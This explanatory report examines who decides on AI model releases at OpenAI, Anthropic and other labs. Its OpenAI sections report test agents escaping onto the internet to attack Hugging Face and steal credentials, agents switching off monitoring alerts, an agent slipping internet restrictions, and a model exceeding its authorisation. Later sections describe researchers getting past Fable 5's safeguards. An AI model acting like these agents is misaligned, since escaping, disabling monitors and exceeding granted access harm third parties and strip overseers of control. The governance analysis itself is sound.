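The newer framework is broader than the Preparedness Framework in some respects. It covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident, a much lower threshold than thousands of casualties. It also covers harmful manipulation, such as election interference, which the Preparedness Framework leaves to other policies.

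The coalition Not For Private Gain nevertheless calls this framework a "watered-down" version of the Preparedness Framework. Its top level for cyber risk is almost the same as the Preparedness Framework's Critical threshold, but it doesn't include an instruction to halt development. It applies mainly to external releases and covers internal deployment only in some cases. The criticism matters because California can penalise OpenAI for breaking this framework, while the stricter promises are in the Preparedness Framework.

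Not For Private Gain overstates the difference between the Preparedness Framework's commitment to outside testing and the newer document's statement that OpenAI "may" seek outside input. The older commitment applies only if OpenAI thinks a release warrants such testing and a suitable tester is available, so management has wide discretion under both documents.

The Frontier Governance Framework forbids a release if the remaining risk is above an acceptable level, but OpenAI decides what is acceptable. It defers to the Preparedness Framework on who approves a release, so management still makes the decision. OpenAI must present the SSC with important changes "for oversight", which is weaker than needing its consent.

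### Is it the second key Altman proposed?

The SSC resembles Altman's 2015 proposals in some ways, but it has much stronger outside enforcement and a less certain role in ordinary launches.

| | Altman's proposals, October and November 2015 | The SSC |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Altman and Musk first, then a five-person board of directors | Directors of the nonprofit, without Altman since September 2024; the chair may not sit on the PBC's board |
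| Trigger | Anything that "could be dangerous", later narrowed to threats to humanity's safety | "Safety and security" actions, with no public definition |
| Default | No release without approval | Management can release unless the committee or board intervenes; the unpublished contract may require approval |
| Enforcement | Bylaws and employment contracts, in the November version | A contract, the PBC's charter and two attorneys general |

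Enforcement is considerably stronger than in 2015, when the directors could have deleted a consent rule from the bylaws by themselves. They would now have to notify California before materially weakening the committee, and they could face a lawsuit.

The main uncertainty is whether a release needs the committee's approval by default or goes ahead unless the committee intervenes. "Effective approval right" sounds like a second key, and Kolter's testimony mentions a "final review" of models, which suggests that the committee sees at least some of them before launch. But under the Preparedness Framework, the only detailed public procedure, management makes the final decision and the board can reverse it afterwards.

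On the public evidence, the SSC can choose to veto a release, whereas a true second key would keep every covered model unreleased until the committee approved it. The difference is small if management always brings major models to the committee in time, but large if it brings one late, classes it as outside "safety and security", or doesn't bring it at all.

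## How has the Safety and Security Committee used its powers?

Zico Kolter, chair of the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), testified at the Musk trial on 12 May 2026 that the committee had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay a model. OpenAI's hardest safety decisions of the year began in July, when AI agents it was testing attacked another company. OpenAI has mostly presented these as company decisions, so it is difficult to tell what part the committee played.

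### Two formal delays

Kolter testified that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models" (trial transcript, volume 11, pages 2169–70, quoted in Not For Private Gain). He said that on many other occasions it had delayed a model by asking for information or more data before its final review, and that nobody had pushed back when it used its authority. Lopatto and Field, who covered the trial live for The Verge, also reported two formal delays.

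It is not known which models the committee delayed, how long the delays lasted or whether OpenAI changed anything before releasing them. A three-day delay for more testing of a minor update would count the same as a two-month delay to rebuild a flagship model's safeguards. The dates of the requests are also unknown, so one or both may have come before October 2025, when the restructuring agreements confirmed that the committee can halt a release.

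The lack of pushback could mean that management respects the committee, or that the committee has asked only for things management could easily accept. The real test would be whether the committee's refusal held when executives badly wanted to launch a model, and Kolter did not describe such a case. His word "requested" is also milder than the committee's formal power, although he may have been describing a polite way of using it.

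The informal delays are better evidence of how releases work. If a question from the committee held up a model, the launch must have been waiting for the committee's review, at least on those occasions. OpenAI's public documents leave unclear whether it needs the committee's approval to launch a model, and these delays are some evidence that in practice it does. But management may have waited out of courtesy, in which case it could launch later models without waiting for the review.

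Kolter had a reason to present his own committee as effective, but he testified under oath. Although Not For Private Gain is critical of OpenAI, its September 2026 report rates the company "compliant" with the commitment to let the committee halt releases, and cites his testimony as the evidence.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face. The attack lasted about two and a half days, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November.

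Not For Private Gain, drawing on reports by OpenAI and outside investigators, says about 700 agents took part in the attack. They ran code on Hugging Face's servers, stole internal credentials and copied several private code repositories. They also gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's systems. Hugging Face said the intruders had accessed five customer datasets but no other customer-facing models or applications, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI said the incident had not affected its customers' data or its services.

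OpenAI had several chances to stop the tests earlier. In May, a team saw agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanging messages, but did not realize this was significant. On 27 June, staff responding to suspicious activity traced it to the tests and advised that stopping them "was not required". On 4 July, the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched the server and resumed the cybersecurity tests on 7 July, a few days before the attack. OpenAI had monitors that could check the agents' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but was not running them on these tests.

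OpenAI did not realise its own agents were responsible for the attack until about a week later, when Hugging Face had already disclosed it publicly.

Staff made the known decisions in this sequence. It is not known whether anyone told the SSC about the earlier escapes or asked it about restarting the tests. OpenAI has said the SSC is overseeing its investigation, so the committee's only confirmed role began after the damage.

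### Why a release veto did not reach the tests

The committee's power to halt a release could not have stopped the attack, because the agents were running in OpenAI's internal tests. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that the tests involved two models, one of them unreleased.

An earlier release review might not have made the other model safe to test. The attorney general's complaint alleges that OpenAI puts safeguards on its public models but deliberately omits or removes them during experiments. Testing without refusals measures a model's abilities more accurately, but a safeguard the committee required before a launch may be missing when staff later test the same model.

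The committee could have made a difference on 7 July if OpenAI had needed its consent to restart the tests. Its members would have had three days to ask why the server had crashed, and the answer might have led them to the agents' messages. But staff would have had to report the crash to them as a safety problem. The people who investigated the suspicious activity in June did not think it serious enough to stop the tests, so they might not have thought it serious enough to tell the directors either. A second key for testing would therefore need to apply even when staff did not recognise the danger, for example by requiring consent for any restart after agents had damaged a system.

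Not For Private Gain argues that the committee's right to approve "safety and security" actions extends to supervising agents and restarting tests. If so, the committee may already have had some power over the tests.

The problem also extended beyond one set of tests. According to the complaint, as described in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI reported in early October that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring. A committee that examines a model shortly before its launch could miss failures like these or learn of them months late.

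### The August pauses and Astra's release

On 7 August, OpenAI warned that GPT-6 Astra might be "Critical" for cybersecurity and paused some work on the model. At the time, it was still fixing the weaknesses that the Hugging Face attack had exposed.

On 18 August OpenAI announced a broader slowdown. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it meant to deploy. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for doing well. OpenAI also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Its president, Greg Brockman, later said the company had paused a quarter of its production engineering projects during a "security sprint" and moved the engineers to securing its systems, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*.

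OpenAI announced the August pauses as its own decisions. Not For Private Gain also attributes them to the company, and its review of the committee's known actions lists only the delays that Kolter described in May. The committee may have pressed for the pauses in private, but its role is not publicly known.

OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September. Two days later, it began releasing Astra to a limited set of organisations and said in *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that paying ChatGPT users would get access "over the coming days". The public version refuses advanced hacking requests. The rating therefore limited what most customers could do with Astra, but it did not keep the model from the public for long.

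Cadena 3's *OpenAI incorpora a un destacado investigador crítico de la IA*, which relays a TechCrunch report, says the SSC has the final say on releases such as Astra's. If so, the committee either approved the launch or chose not to stop it. But the article does not report a vote, and OpenAI's published framework gives the decision to management and allows the committee to intervene. The article is therefore weak evidence that the committee held a second key in this case.

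The committee had only two days after the rating was confirmed to request the kind of extra data that Kolter said had delayed earlier models. However, its members could have followed the testing for nearly four weeks after the first warning, and they may have settled their questions during August.

Astra may also have had a problem that a review in launch week would have come too late to fix. Not For Private Gain repeats a rumour that the model uses a technique that makes it smarter and cheaper to run but harder to monitor. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* (Korbak, Wang and Balesni, October 2026), a letter by three safety employees whom OpenAI had just dismissed, gives the concern some support. Tomek Korbak had worked on finding out why the written reasoning of "Astra-class models" had become harder to monitor. The letter treats this decline as real but does not confirm the rumoured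 technique.

A company makes that kind of trade-off while designing and training a model, so reversing it at the release review could mean retraining the model at great expense.

### The September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI stopped work again in late September. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that on 20 September an agent in a training run got past internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused other training and testing of its most capable models, along with any other work in which those models used tools. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites. The two explanations can both be true, since a new escape would have been more alarming after those incidents.

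This pause covered the kind of internal work that had led to the Hugging Face attack, so it went further than a halt on releases. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident in its additional safeguards.

In an essay published on 30 November, Altman and Brockman cited the pause as a safety decision that had hurt the company competitively, according to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*. They complained that OpenAI often makes such decisions without knowing whether other labs follow similar standards. The essay attributes the pause to OpenAI as a whole. Even a pause that hurts the company competitively differs from a veto if management can end it without anyone else's consent.

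On 28 September, news emerged of what may be the clearest case of OpenAI withholding a model for safety reasons in 2026. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the company had dropped plans to release GPT-6.1 Astra publicly in October, after internal tests in which the model did not reliably keep to what it was authorised to do.

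If the SSC insisted on that decision, it used its power much more forcefully than in the delays Kolter described. If management decided alone, OpenAI's release gate worked without a second key. Reuters' headline credits OpenAI, which fits either explanation, so the case should not count as a committee veto without further evidence.

### Does the committee have enough people and independence?

Not For Private Gain's September report argues that the committee is not equipped to oversee a company with this many safety problems. Its five authors work for the advocacy groups Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode AI. They campaigned over the restructuring and still consider it "a major loss for the public".

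Their argument starts with the fact that the committee's members are part-time and it has no known staff. According to the attorney general's complaint, OpenAI later told California investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing. If a committee member spent half a day on each, 80 incidents would take eight working weeks. The nonprofit has hired people for its grantmaking, but as of September it had no chief executive.

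The critics also point to the overlap between the two boards, which means most directors would have to explain a costly delay to investors. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), another critical assessment, adds that some directors have financial ties to firms that deal with OpenAI. For example, it says that Altman, Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo hold shares in Cerebras, which signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the restructuring agreement. Such ties give some directors a personal interest in OpenAI's growth, in addition to their duties to its investors, though they would not necessarily change a director's view of a particular model.

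Not For Private Gain's other main complaint is that OpenAI began revising its safety rules only after an incident. In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promises to review the document at least once a year and "potentially" update it. By September the text was 17 months old, but OpenAI may still have kept its promise, because it could have reviewed the text without changing it.

The people making this case acknowledge that much of it relies on what OpenAI has not disclosed. The committee could have advisers whom OpenAI has never mentioned, or its members could be working far more hours than an ordinary director. OpenAI could address this fairly easily by publishing the committee's budget and the number of people who support it.

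Kolter's testimony provides part of a defence. He told the court that about 200 people at OpenAI work on safety, in teams that build safeguards, test models, train them to behave as intended and investigate problems. When lawyers brought up two safety teams that OpenAI had dissolved, he said that other teams were doing some of their research. On this view, the committee needs to read the specialists' findings and ask good questions rather than repeat their work.

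That defence looks weaker after the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI's staff misjudged warning signs in May, June and July. A committee that relied on the same staff would probably have received the same reassuring advice. Even two or three analysts who reported only to the committee could have looked through incident logs and asked why the server had crashed.

A committee without such analysts depends on employees willing to bring it bad news. The three dismissed employees, two of whom had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, addressed their October letter to the SSC and other bodies. They warned that the way OpenAI fired them had made former colleagues afraid to speak. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and to set out clearly how staff may deal with independent safety organisations.

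The letter gives only one side of the dismissals, that of people who had just lost their jobs. They say they acted in good faith and within the company's norms at the time. Even if OpenAI had fair grounds to dismiss them, the committee would have a problem if other staff concluded that raising a concern was risky.

### A new member

On 9 September 2026 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined the nonprofit's board and the SSC. He worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and helped develop a now common method of training chatbots on people's judgements of their answers. Raj reports in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks* that he is also a non-voting observer on the board of the business.

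Christiano fills the second nonprofit-only seat, which was still open when Not For Private Gain compiled its September report. He also sits on the Safety and Security Committee, which the restructuring agreements did not require.

*OpenAI Report Card* calls the appointment the bare minimum, because nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors still sit on both boards. It also suggests the appointment was a public relations exercise, since OpenAI was facing an uproar over its agents at the time.

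Christiano was an unlikely choice if OpenAI wanted reassuring publicity. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. His estimates, which he stressed were subjective, put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He also wrote that developers should slow down where necessary, and that other members of the committee were taking the problem seriously.

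He brings technical knowledge and has no vote on the company's commercial decisions. But Cadena 3 reports that he also continues to advise the US government, where he is to stay out of model evaluations and matters involving OpenAI. Adding another expert who has other work does not solve the committee's shortage of time.

Christiano said his decision to join was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices. He asked the world to judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". The SSC itself is hard to judge that way because nobody outside OpenAI can verify what its two formal delays achieved, and Kolter had not commented publicly on the recent incidents by the time Christiano joined. TechCrunch asked OpenAI for Kolter's view of the company's approach to safety after the incidents but received no reply.

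### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation of OpenAI in September, subpoenaed the company on 30 September and sued it on 16 November. His complaint alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards, ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped, and misled the public about its precautions. Bonta said the Hugging Face attack was "the predictable result of an internal culture" that put growth before safety, in a statement quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI* (2026).

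Xinhua reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of the 80-odd incidents it acknowledged to investigators. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that these are losses of control the company itself reported, not confirmed cyberattacks. Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation by sending mostly public material and redacted messages. If the case reaches discovery, OpenAI's internal documents might show how many of the incidents the SSC knew about.

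Bonta is suing under California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws rather than for breach of the restructuring agreement. He may have found these laws a better fit because the agreement's clearest promise is that the committee can halt a release, and the attack did not involve a release. His choice of claims does not mean he is satisfied with how OpenAI has kept the agreement.

The defendants include both OpenAI's business and the nonprofit whose committee is supposed to oversee it. Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and remove the danger to the public. He also seeks civil penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each proven violation, and any profits from the alleged conduct. The penalties could be small for a company of OpenAI's size unless the court counts many violations. An order on how OpenAI tests its models would matter more, because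 it could restrict internal work that a release veto does not cover.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He said that since the attack the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for detecting agents that depart from their instructions. OpenAI has called the attack a "warning shot" and promised to spend significantly more on intervening when agents misbehave. No court has yet ruled on Bonta's claims.

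In the same week as the lawsuit, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside evaluators: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the evaluators will have access to internal models and, where necessary, to source code, training data and monitoring systems. For example, METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and Apollo will study whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether existing safeguards would catch them. The evaluators could help the SSC if they brought problems directly to it, but the arrangements ITPro describes centre on public reports and helping OpenAI's own researchers.

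OpenAI also has to publish a report at least once a year on its progress towards its mission. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to use the first report to explain when and how the committee had delayed releases, what staff had told the committee about the agents' earlier escapes, and how many people supported its work. The report was due around the end of October 2026, a year after the restructuring, but OpenAI does not appear to have published it by the end of November.

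## Who decides on releases at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI?

At all five companies, executives normally decide whether to release a model. Anthropic appears to be the only one whose published rules sometimes require approval from people whom management did not choose, namely the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust. This outside body also elects most of Anthropic's directors.

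The table describes each company's procedure. Anthropic's safety framework dates from July 2026. The other four date from 2025, and the companies may have revised them since.

| Company | Who approves a release | Who else can block it under the framework | Who appoints these people | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The board and the Trust, if the case for going ahead relies heavily on comparisons with rivals | The Trust elects most directors and chooses its own members; the officer is an employee | System cards, and a redacted Risk Report every three to six months |
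| Google DeepMind | An internal council, once a model reaches a capability threshold | Nobody outside Google | Google's management | Model cards, and safety reports on some models |
| Meta | A group of senior leaders | Nobody named | Meta's management | The framework, and safety reports on some models |
| Microsoft | Executives in charge of AI governance, or their delegates | Nobody named, though the board has general oversight | Microsoft's management and board | The framework and general reports on responsible AI |
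| xAI | Nobody named | Nobody named | xAI's management | The framework, and model cards, in one case six weeks after launch |

Directors can usually overrule management, but that power matters little at Meta and xAI because Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk control the votes that elect the directors.

### Anthropic's two approvers

Under Anthropic's safety framework, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), staff experts assess the risks of the company's models and explain their reasoning in a Risk Report, which colleagues then check for weaknesses. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether any release that depends on it can go ahead.

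The board and the Trust receive the decision afterwards, along with the report and the internal feedback. In ordinary cases they can object, but the policy does not require the company to wait for their response before launching.

The officer's duties include approving deployment decisions, so Amodei should not be able to launch a model alone. The policy does not cover what happens if the two disagree or who appoints and dismisses the officer.

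Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's seven co-founders, held the post in 2025. He was also chief science officer, so he had to approve models that came out of research he helped to lead. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists him as holding about 242 million shares, including some options, in September 2026. Someone in his position knows the models well but is close to the team that builds them and has a large financial stake in the company's success.

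Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, so most launches do not come with one. When it releases a model that it considers significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, it publishes a separate analysis of that model. For some models used only inside the company, the analysis is due within 30 days after Anthropic determines that they pose significantly greater risks. In its next Risk Report, Anthropic must also look back at the decision to use them. Anthropic discloses more about internal deployment than most developers do, but it can publish its review after a model has been in use for weeks.

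Anthropic's staff see more of its Risk Reports than the public does. At least 200 employees must receive each report without redactions, and the rest of the regular staff get a version with very few. Anyone who thinks the company has broken the policy can report it anonymously. If the complaint is about the Responsible Scaling Officer, at least one possible recipient must be a director. Employees can't block a launch, but an executive who wanted to hide a bad test result would have to hide it from many of them.

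### When the board and the Trust must approve

Anthropic's board and the Trust must both approve a Risk Report if "marginal risk analysis" plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. Marginal risk analysis is the argument that Anthropic's model adds little danger because other companies' models are already dangerous.

Suppose a new model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, and Anthropic's filters would stop most such requests but not all. Management might still want to launch because a rival already sells an equally capable model with no filters. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could not approve a launch on those grounds by themselves, and would need both the directors and the trustees to agree.

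This is the closest Anthropic comes to a second key outside management. It applies when a second key would be most useful, since the company would be admitting that the overall risk is high. But it depends on whether the comparison with rivals played a "major role", and the Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the policy's terms. An officer who thought the filters were the main reason for confidence could treat the comparison as minor and leave out the board and the Trust.

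The approval also applies to the Risk Report rather than to a particular launch. If Anthropic releases a model between reports, it is unclear whether the analysis it publishes with that model needs the same approval.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz lists the "veto points" held by executives, the board and the Trust among the commitments that seem to matter most. But he thinks the policy still depends on trusting Anthropic, because the company can change it at any time.

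The procedure for changing the policy supports his worry. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them "in consultation with" the Trust. The directors could therefore remove the Trust's right of approval even if the trustees objected. The trustees' main remedy would be to replace the directors they had elected.

### What can the Long-Term Benefit Trust do?

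The Trust has no general power over releases. Its main power is over who sits on the board, which it can use to influence releases indirectly.

Like OpenAI's business, Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) gives the company's stated purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the founders wanted more than this legal status because the law allows directors of such a company to consider the public but does not make them answer to the public if they fail to.

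The Trust is supposed to fill that gap. It is designed for five trustees who have no financial interest in the company, serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. Anthropic announced that the trustees have appointed Ben Bernanke, former chair of the US Federal Reserve. The Trust holds a single special share that lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors. It can't dismiss Amodei directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, so it would have to elect directors willing to do so.

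The trustees have the same strong but clumsy power that OpenAI's nonprofit directors used in November 2023, with an extra step. If they objected to a launch, they would have to replace directors, who would then have to overrule or dismiss the chief executive. By then, the model would probably already be public.

In April 2026 Anthropic gave the Trust some powers that are easier to use. Under version 3.2 of the policy, the Trust can request an outside review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic must brief the Trust regularly (Anthropic, 2026). The Trust must also approve the reviewers, who must not have a financial interest in the company.

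The reviewers see nearly everything and can publish their criticism, but they can't block a release. Anthropic sends them the report within a week of sending it to the board and the Trust, and asks for their comments within 30 days. A model could therefore be on sale for weeks before the public can read the criticism. Anthropic hopes the reviewers will eventually finish before the board and the Trust consider the report, which would make their review much more useful to both bodies.

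Outside review is compulsory only if a report covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out information that an outside safety researcher would need to judge the risk. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has probably doubled the pace of AI progress. Many dangerous models would fall well short of both thresholds.

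### A majority with an empty seat

The Trust has not always used its power to appoint a majority of the board. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the online forum LessWrong, describes the board in early October 2026. The Trust could fill four of the seven seats but had filled only three. Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, held two, and a director elected by investors held another.

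If the three directors elected by the Trust had voted to stop a launch and the other three had voted to allow it, Amodei, as chief executive, would have had the deciding vote and could have approved the launch. The trustees were partly responsible for this weakness, because they could have prevented it by filling the fourth seat.

Under Anthropic's October 2026 filing for a stock-market listing, the Trust keeps its majority but the founders control most other votes. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the seven co-founders will together hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of directors the Trust does not choose. Outside investors would therefore find it very hard to force a launch by replacing directors. This protects the founders' approach to releases from investor pressure, whether or not that approach is cautious.

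According to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the founders could also overrule the Trust if they had the employees' support. The Trust is therefore weakest when the founders and staff are on the same side of a dispute. This could happen over a popular launch or an attempt to remove a popular chief executive. Loops notes that the agreement governing the Trust is not public, so outsiders can't check all the conditions under which others could dissolve or bypass the Trust.

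Mowshowitz also thinks the Trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. Its chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, works in global health, and Bernanke is an economist. Trustees with these backgrounds may be good at spotting weak arguments or conflicts of interest, but they would need technical help to tell when a test had missed a dangerous ability.

The board has its own safety and risk committee, whose members are Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The Trust elected both. Narasimhan has useful experience because drug companies need a regulator's approval before they can sell a product, but he also has a large company to run. The policy does not require releases to wait for this committee.

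Anthropic's directors are also freer to weigh profits than OpenAI's. OpenAI promised two attorneys general that the directors of its business would consider only its mission when deciding safety issues. Anthropic was never a nonprofit and has no known agreement of that kind, so its directors may balance a launch's risks against its value to shareholders. NDTV Profit reports that Anthropic warns investors that its public purpose could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities. The warning would help Anthropic answer a shareholder who complained about a delay, but it does not oblige the company to delay anything.

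Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, wants investors to test whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target. The evidence will come when Anthropic is behind on sales and has a model of doubtful safety ready to launch, not from the filing.

### Why Anthropic dropped its pause commitment

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. It had previously described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risks "below acceptable levels". Version 3.0 removed this language and now separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals' actions from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

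Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argues that if it stopped to build better safeguards while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who thought unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

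Anthropic's other reason is that the old version gave its staff an incentive to conclude that a model had not reached a higher capability threshold. As Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI, reaching one could have triggered very expensive safeguards or a pause. Under the new version, the company can admit that a risk is high without having to stop, so it has less reason to deceive itself.

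This is a real problem with thresholds, and OpenAI's framework has it too. But removing the consequence is an odd way to fix it. A company could instead have let someone with no stake in the launch decide whether the model had reached the threshold, which would have kept both the honest measurement and the pause.

The old commitment was weaker than many people thought. An "escape clause" in a footnote would have let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent protection. Williams and Freund doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused. They disliked the new version at first but came to view it more positively, because they would rather a company admit its limits than maintain a promise it will not honor.

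They still think the change makes it more likely that Anthropic will release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking a promise to pause would have attracted public scrutiny and perhaps regulators. Admitting the danger in a Risk Report and defending the launch anyway will not cause the same alarm. They also worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without publishing more in return.

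Anthropic still promises to delay in two cases. The first is when it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no rival will soon have one. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every rival with such a model has contained the risk, but has not yet matched them itself. Both promises depend on Anthropic's own assessment of its competitors, and neither covers less capable models.

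In April Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks appropriate. Any company has that freedom, but a second key is meant to work when the company does not want to pause.

Williams and Freund suggest requiring the board's approval before Anthropic deploys any model above a certain capability level, which would be a fairly easy improvement. Version 3.4 does not include such a rule. With one, whether a launch needed the directors' approval would depend on what the model could do, rather than on which argument management used to justify launching it.

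### Claude Opus 4: stricter safeguards as a precaution

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 with stronger protections than it had used for any earlier model. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025 grouped safeguards into "AI Safety Levels". A model could have the ordinary Level 2 safeguards only if it was sufficiently far from the capability thresholds; otherwise, it needed Level 3.

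Anthropic worried that Opus 4 might significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological or similar weapons. It had not established that the model could do this, but could not rule it out as it had for earlier models. The company therefore used the Level 3 safeguards as a precaution, including filters for dangerous requests, tighter access controls and stronger protection against theft of the model's weights.

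The policy gave the decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who had to inform the board and the Trust but did not need either body's approval. The outcome was a launch with conditions, the kind of result a board with the power to demand safeguards might have produced.

The case is good evidence that a threshold can change a release even when management alone controls the decision. Anthropic accepted extra costs and some wrongly blocked requests, without proof that its model was dangerous, because staff had to show that the model was far enough from the threshold and could not.

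It also shows how easily a company can adjust its own standard. On 14 May, eight days before the launch, Anthropic narrowed the Level 3 security rules so that they no longer covered employees with sophisticated means of stealing a model. It argued that this was acceptable because the main danger came from large numbers of users getting past the filters, and few employees could steal the model anyway. That argument may be right, but the public had only about a week to examine it, and no one outside Anthropic had to approve the change.

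### Claude Mythos Preview: a restriction the policy did not require

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave access only to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, a programme in which companies use Anthropic's models to find and fix flaws in their own software. Anthropic restricted access out of concern that criminal hackers could also use the model to find flaws, and the restriction gave defenders a head start.

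Anthropic presented this as its own choice. Its Responsible Scaling Policy did not clearly require it, because none of the policy's capability thresholds covers hacking. Williams and Freund observe that earlier versions kept cyber operations under assessment without making them a formal category, and that version 3.0 removed all mention of them.

Management therefore went outside its main safety rules to impose one of its strictest limits on a release. This counts in the executives' favour, since they probably gave up sales. But an outsider who relied on the policy to predict Anthropic's behaviour would have been wrong in this case, and might next time expect a limit that management does not impose. The policy set no thresholds for hacking, so a different chief executive could have released Mythos Preview to everyone without crossing one.

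A restricted release also has commercial benefits. The partners are large organisations that can pay well, and a model described as too dangerous for the public gets a lot of attention. These benefits make the decision weaker evidence that Anthropic would accept a loss for safety, though they do not make the danger less real.

### Claude Fable 5: stopped after launch by the government

Anthropic tried to make the next model in this line safe enough for general use. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it released one underlying model in two forms on 9 June 2026. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went to the public. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of Glasswing partners for defensive work.

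Three days later, the US government applied export controls to both models. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that the directive came from the Department of Commerce. The directive required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using the models, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

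The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. They had got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic says it tested the same tasks on weaker models, and that several found the same flaws and all could write the exploit code. In its view, the researchers had only got the model to do routine defensive work that the filters blocked as an extra margin of safety.

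Anthropic nevertheless trained a new filter that, by the company's own measurement, blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. On 26 June the government approved renewed access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again the next day, 19 days after the suspension.

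Anthropic had a strong incentive to describe the flaw as minor, and the account of the government's reasons also comes from Anthropic. The company reports that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, called its safeguards extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic is right about the weaker models, the suspension did almost nothing to keep dangerous capabilities from attackers, who could have used those models instead. The suspension also took a useful tool from many people who defend software. The government may have had other information, or may have wanted to know how serious the flaw was before letting the public keep using the model.

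The order restricted a release more than anything the board or the Trust is known to have done. Anthropic could not restore general access until an outside authority agreed, so for 19 days the government held what was nearly a second key. It used that power after the launch, and without an agreed standard for how serious a flaw had to be. Anthropic has since proposed a standard that scores a bypass on how much it adds to existing tools, how many tasks it works for, and how easily an attacker could find and use it.

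Had Anthropic published the model's weights on 9 June, the order would have come three days too late.

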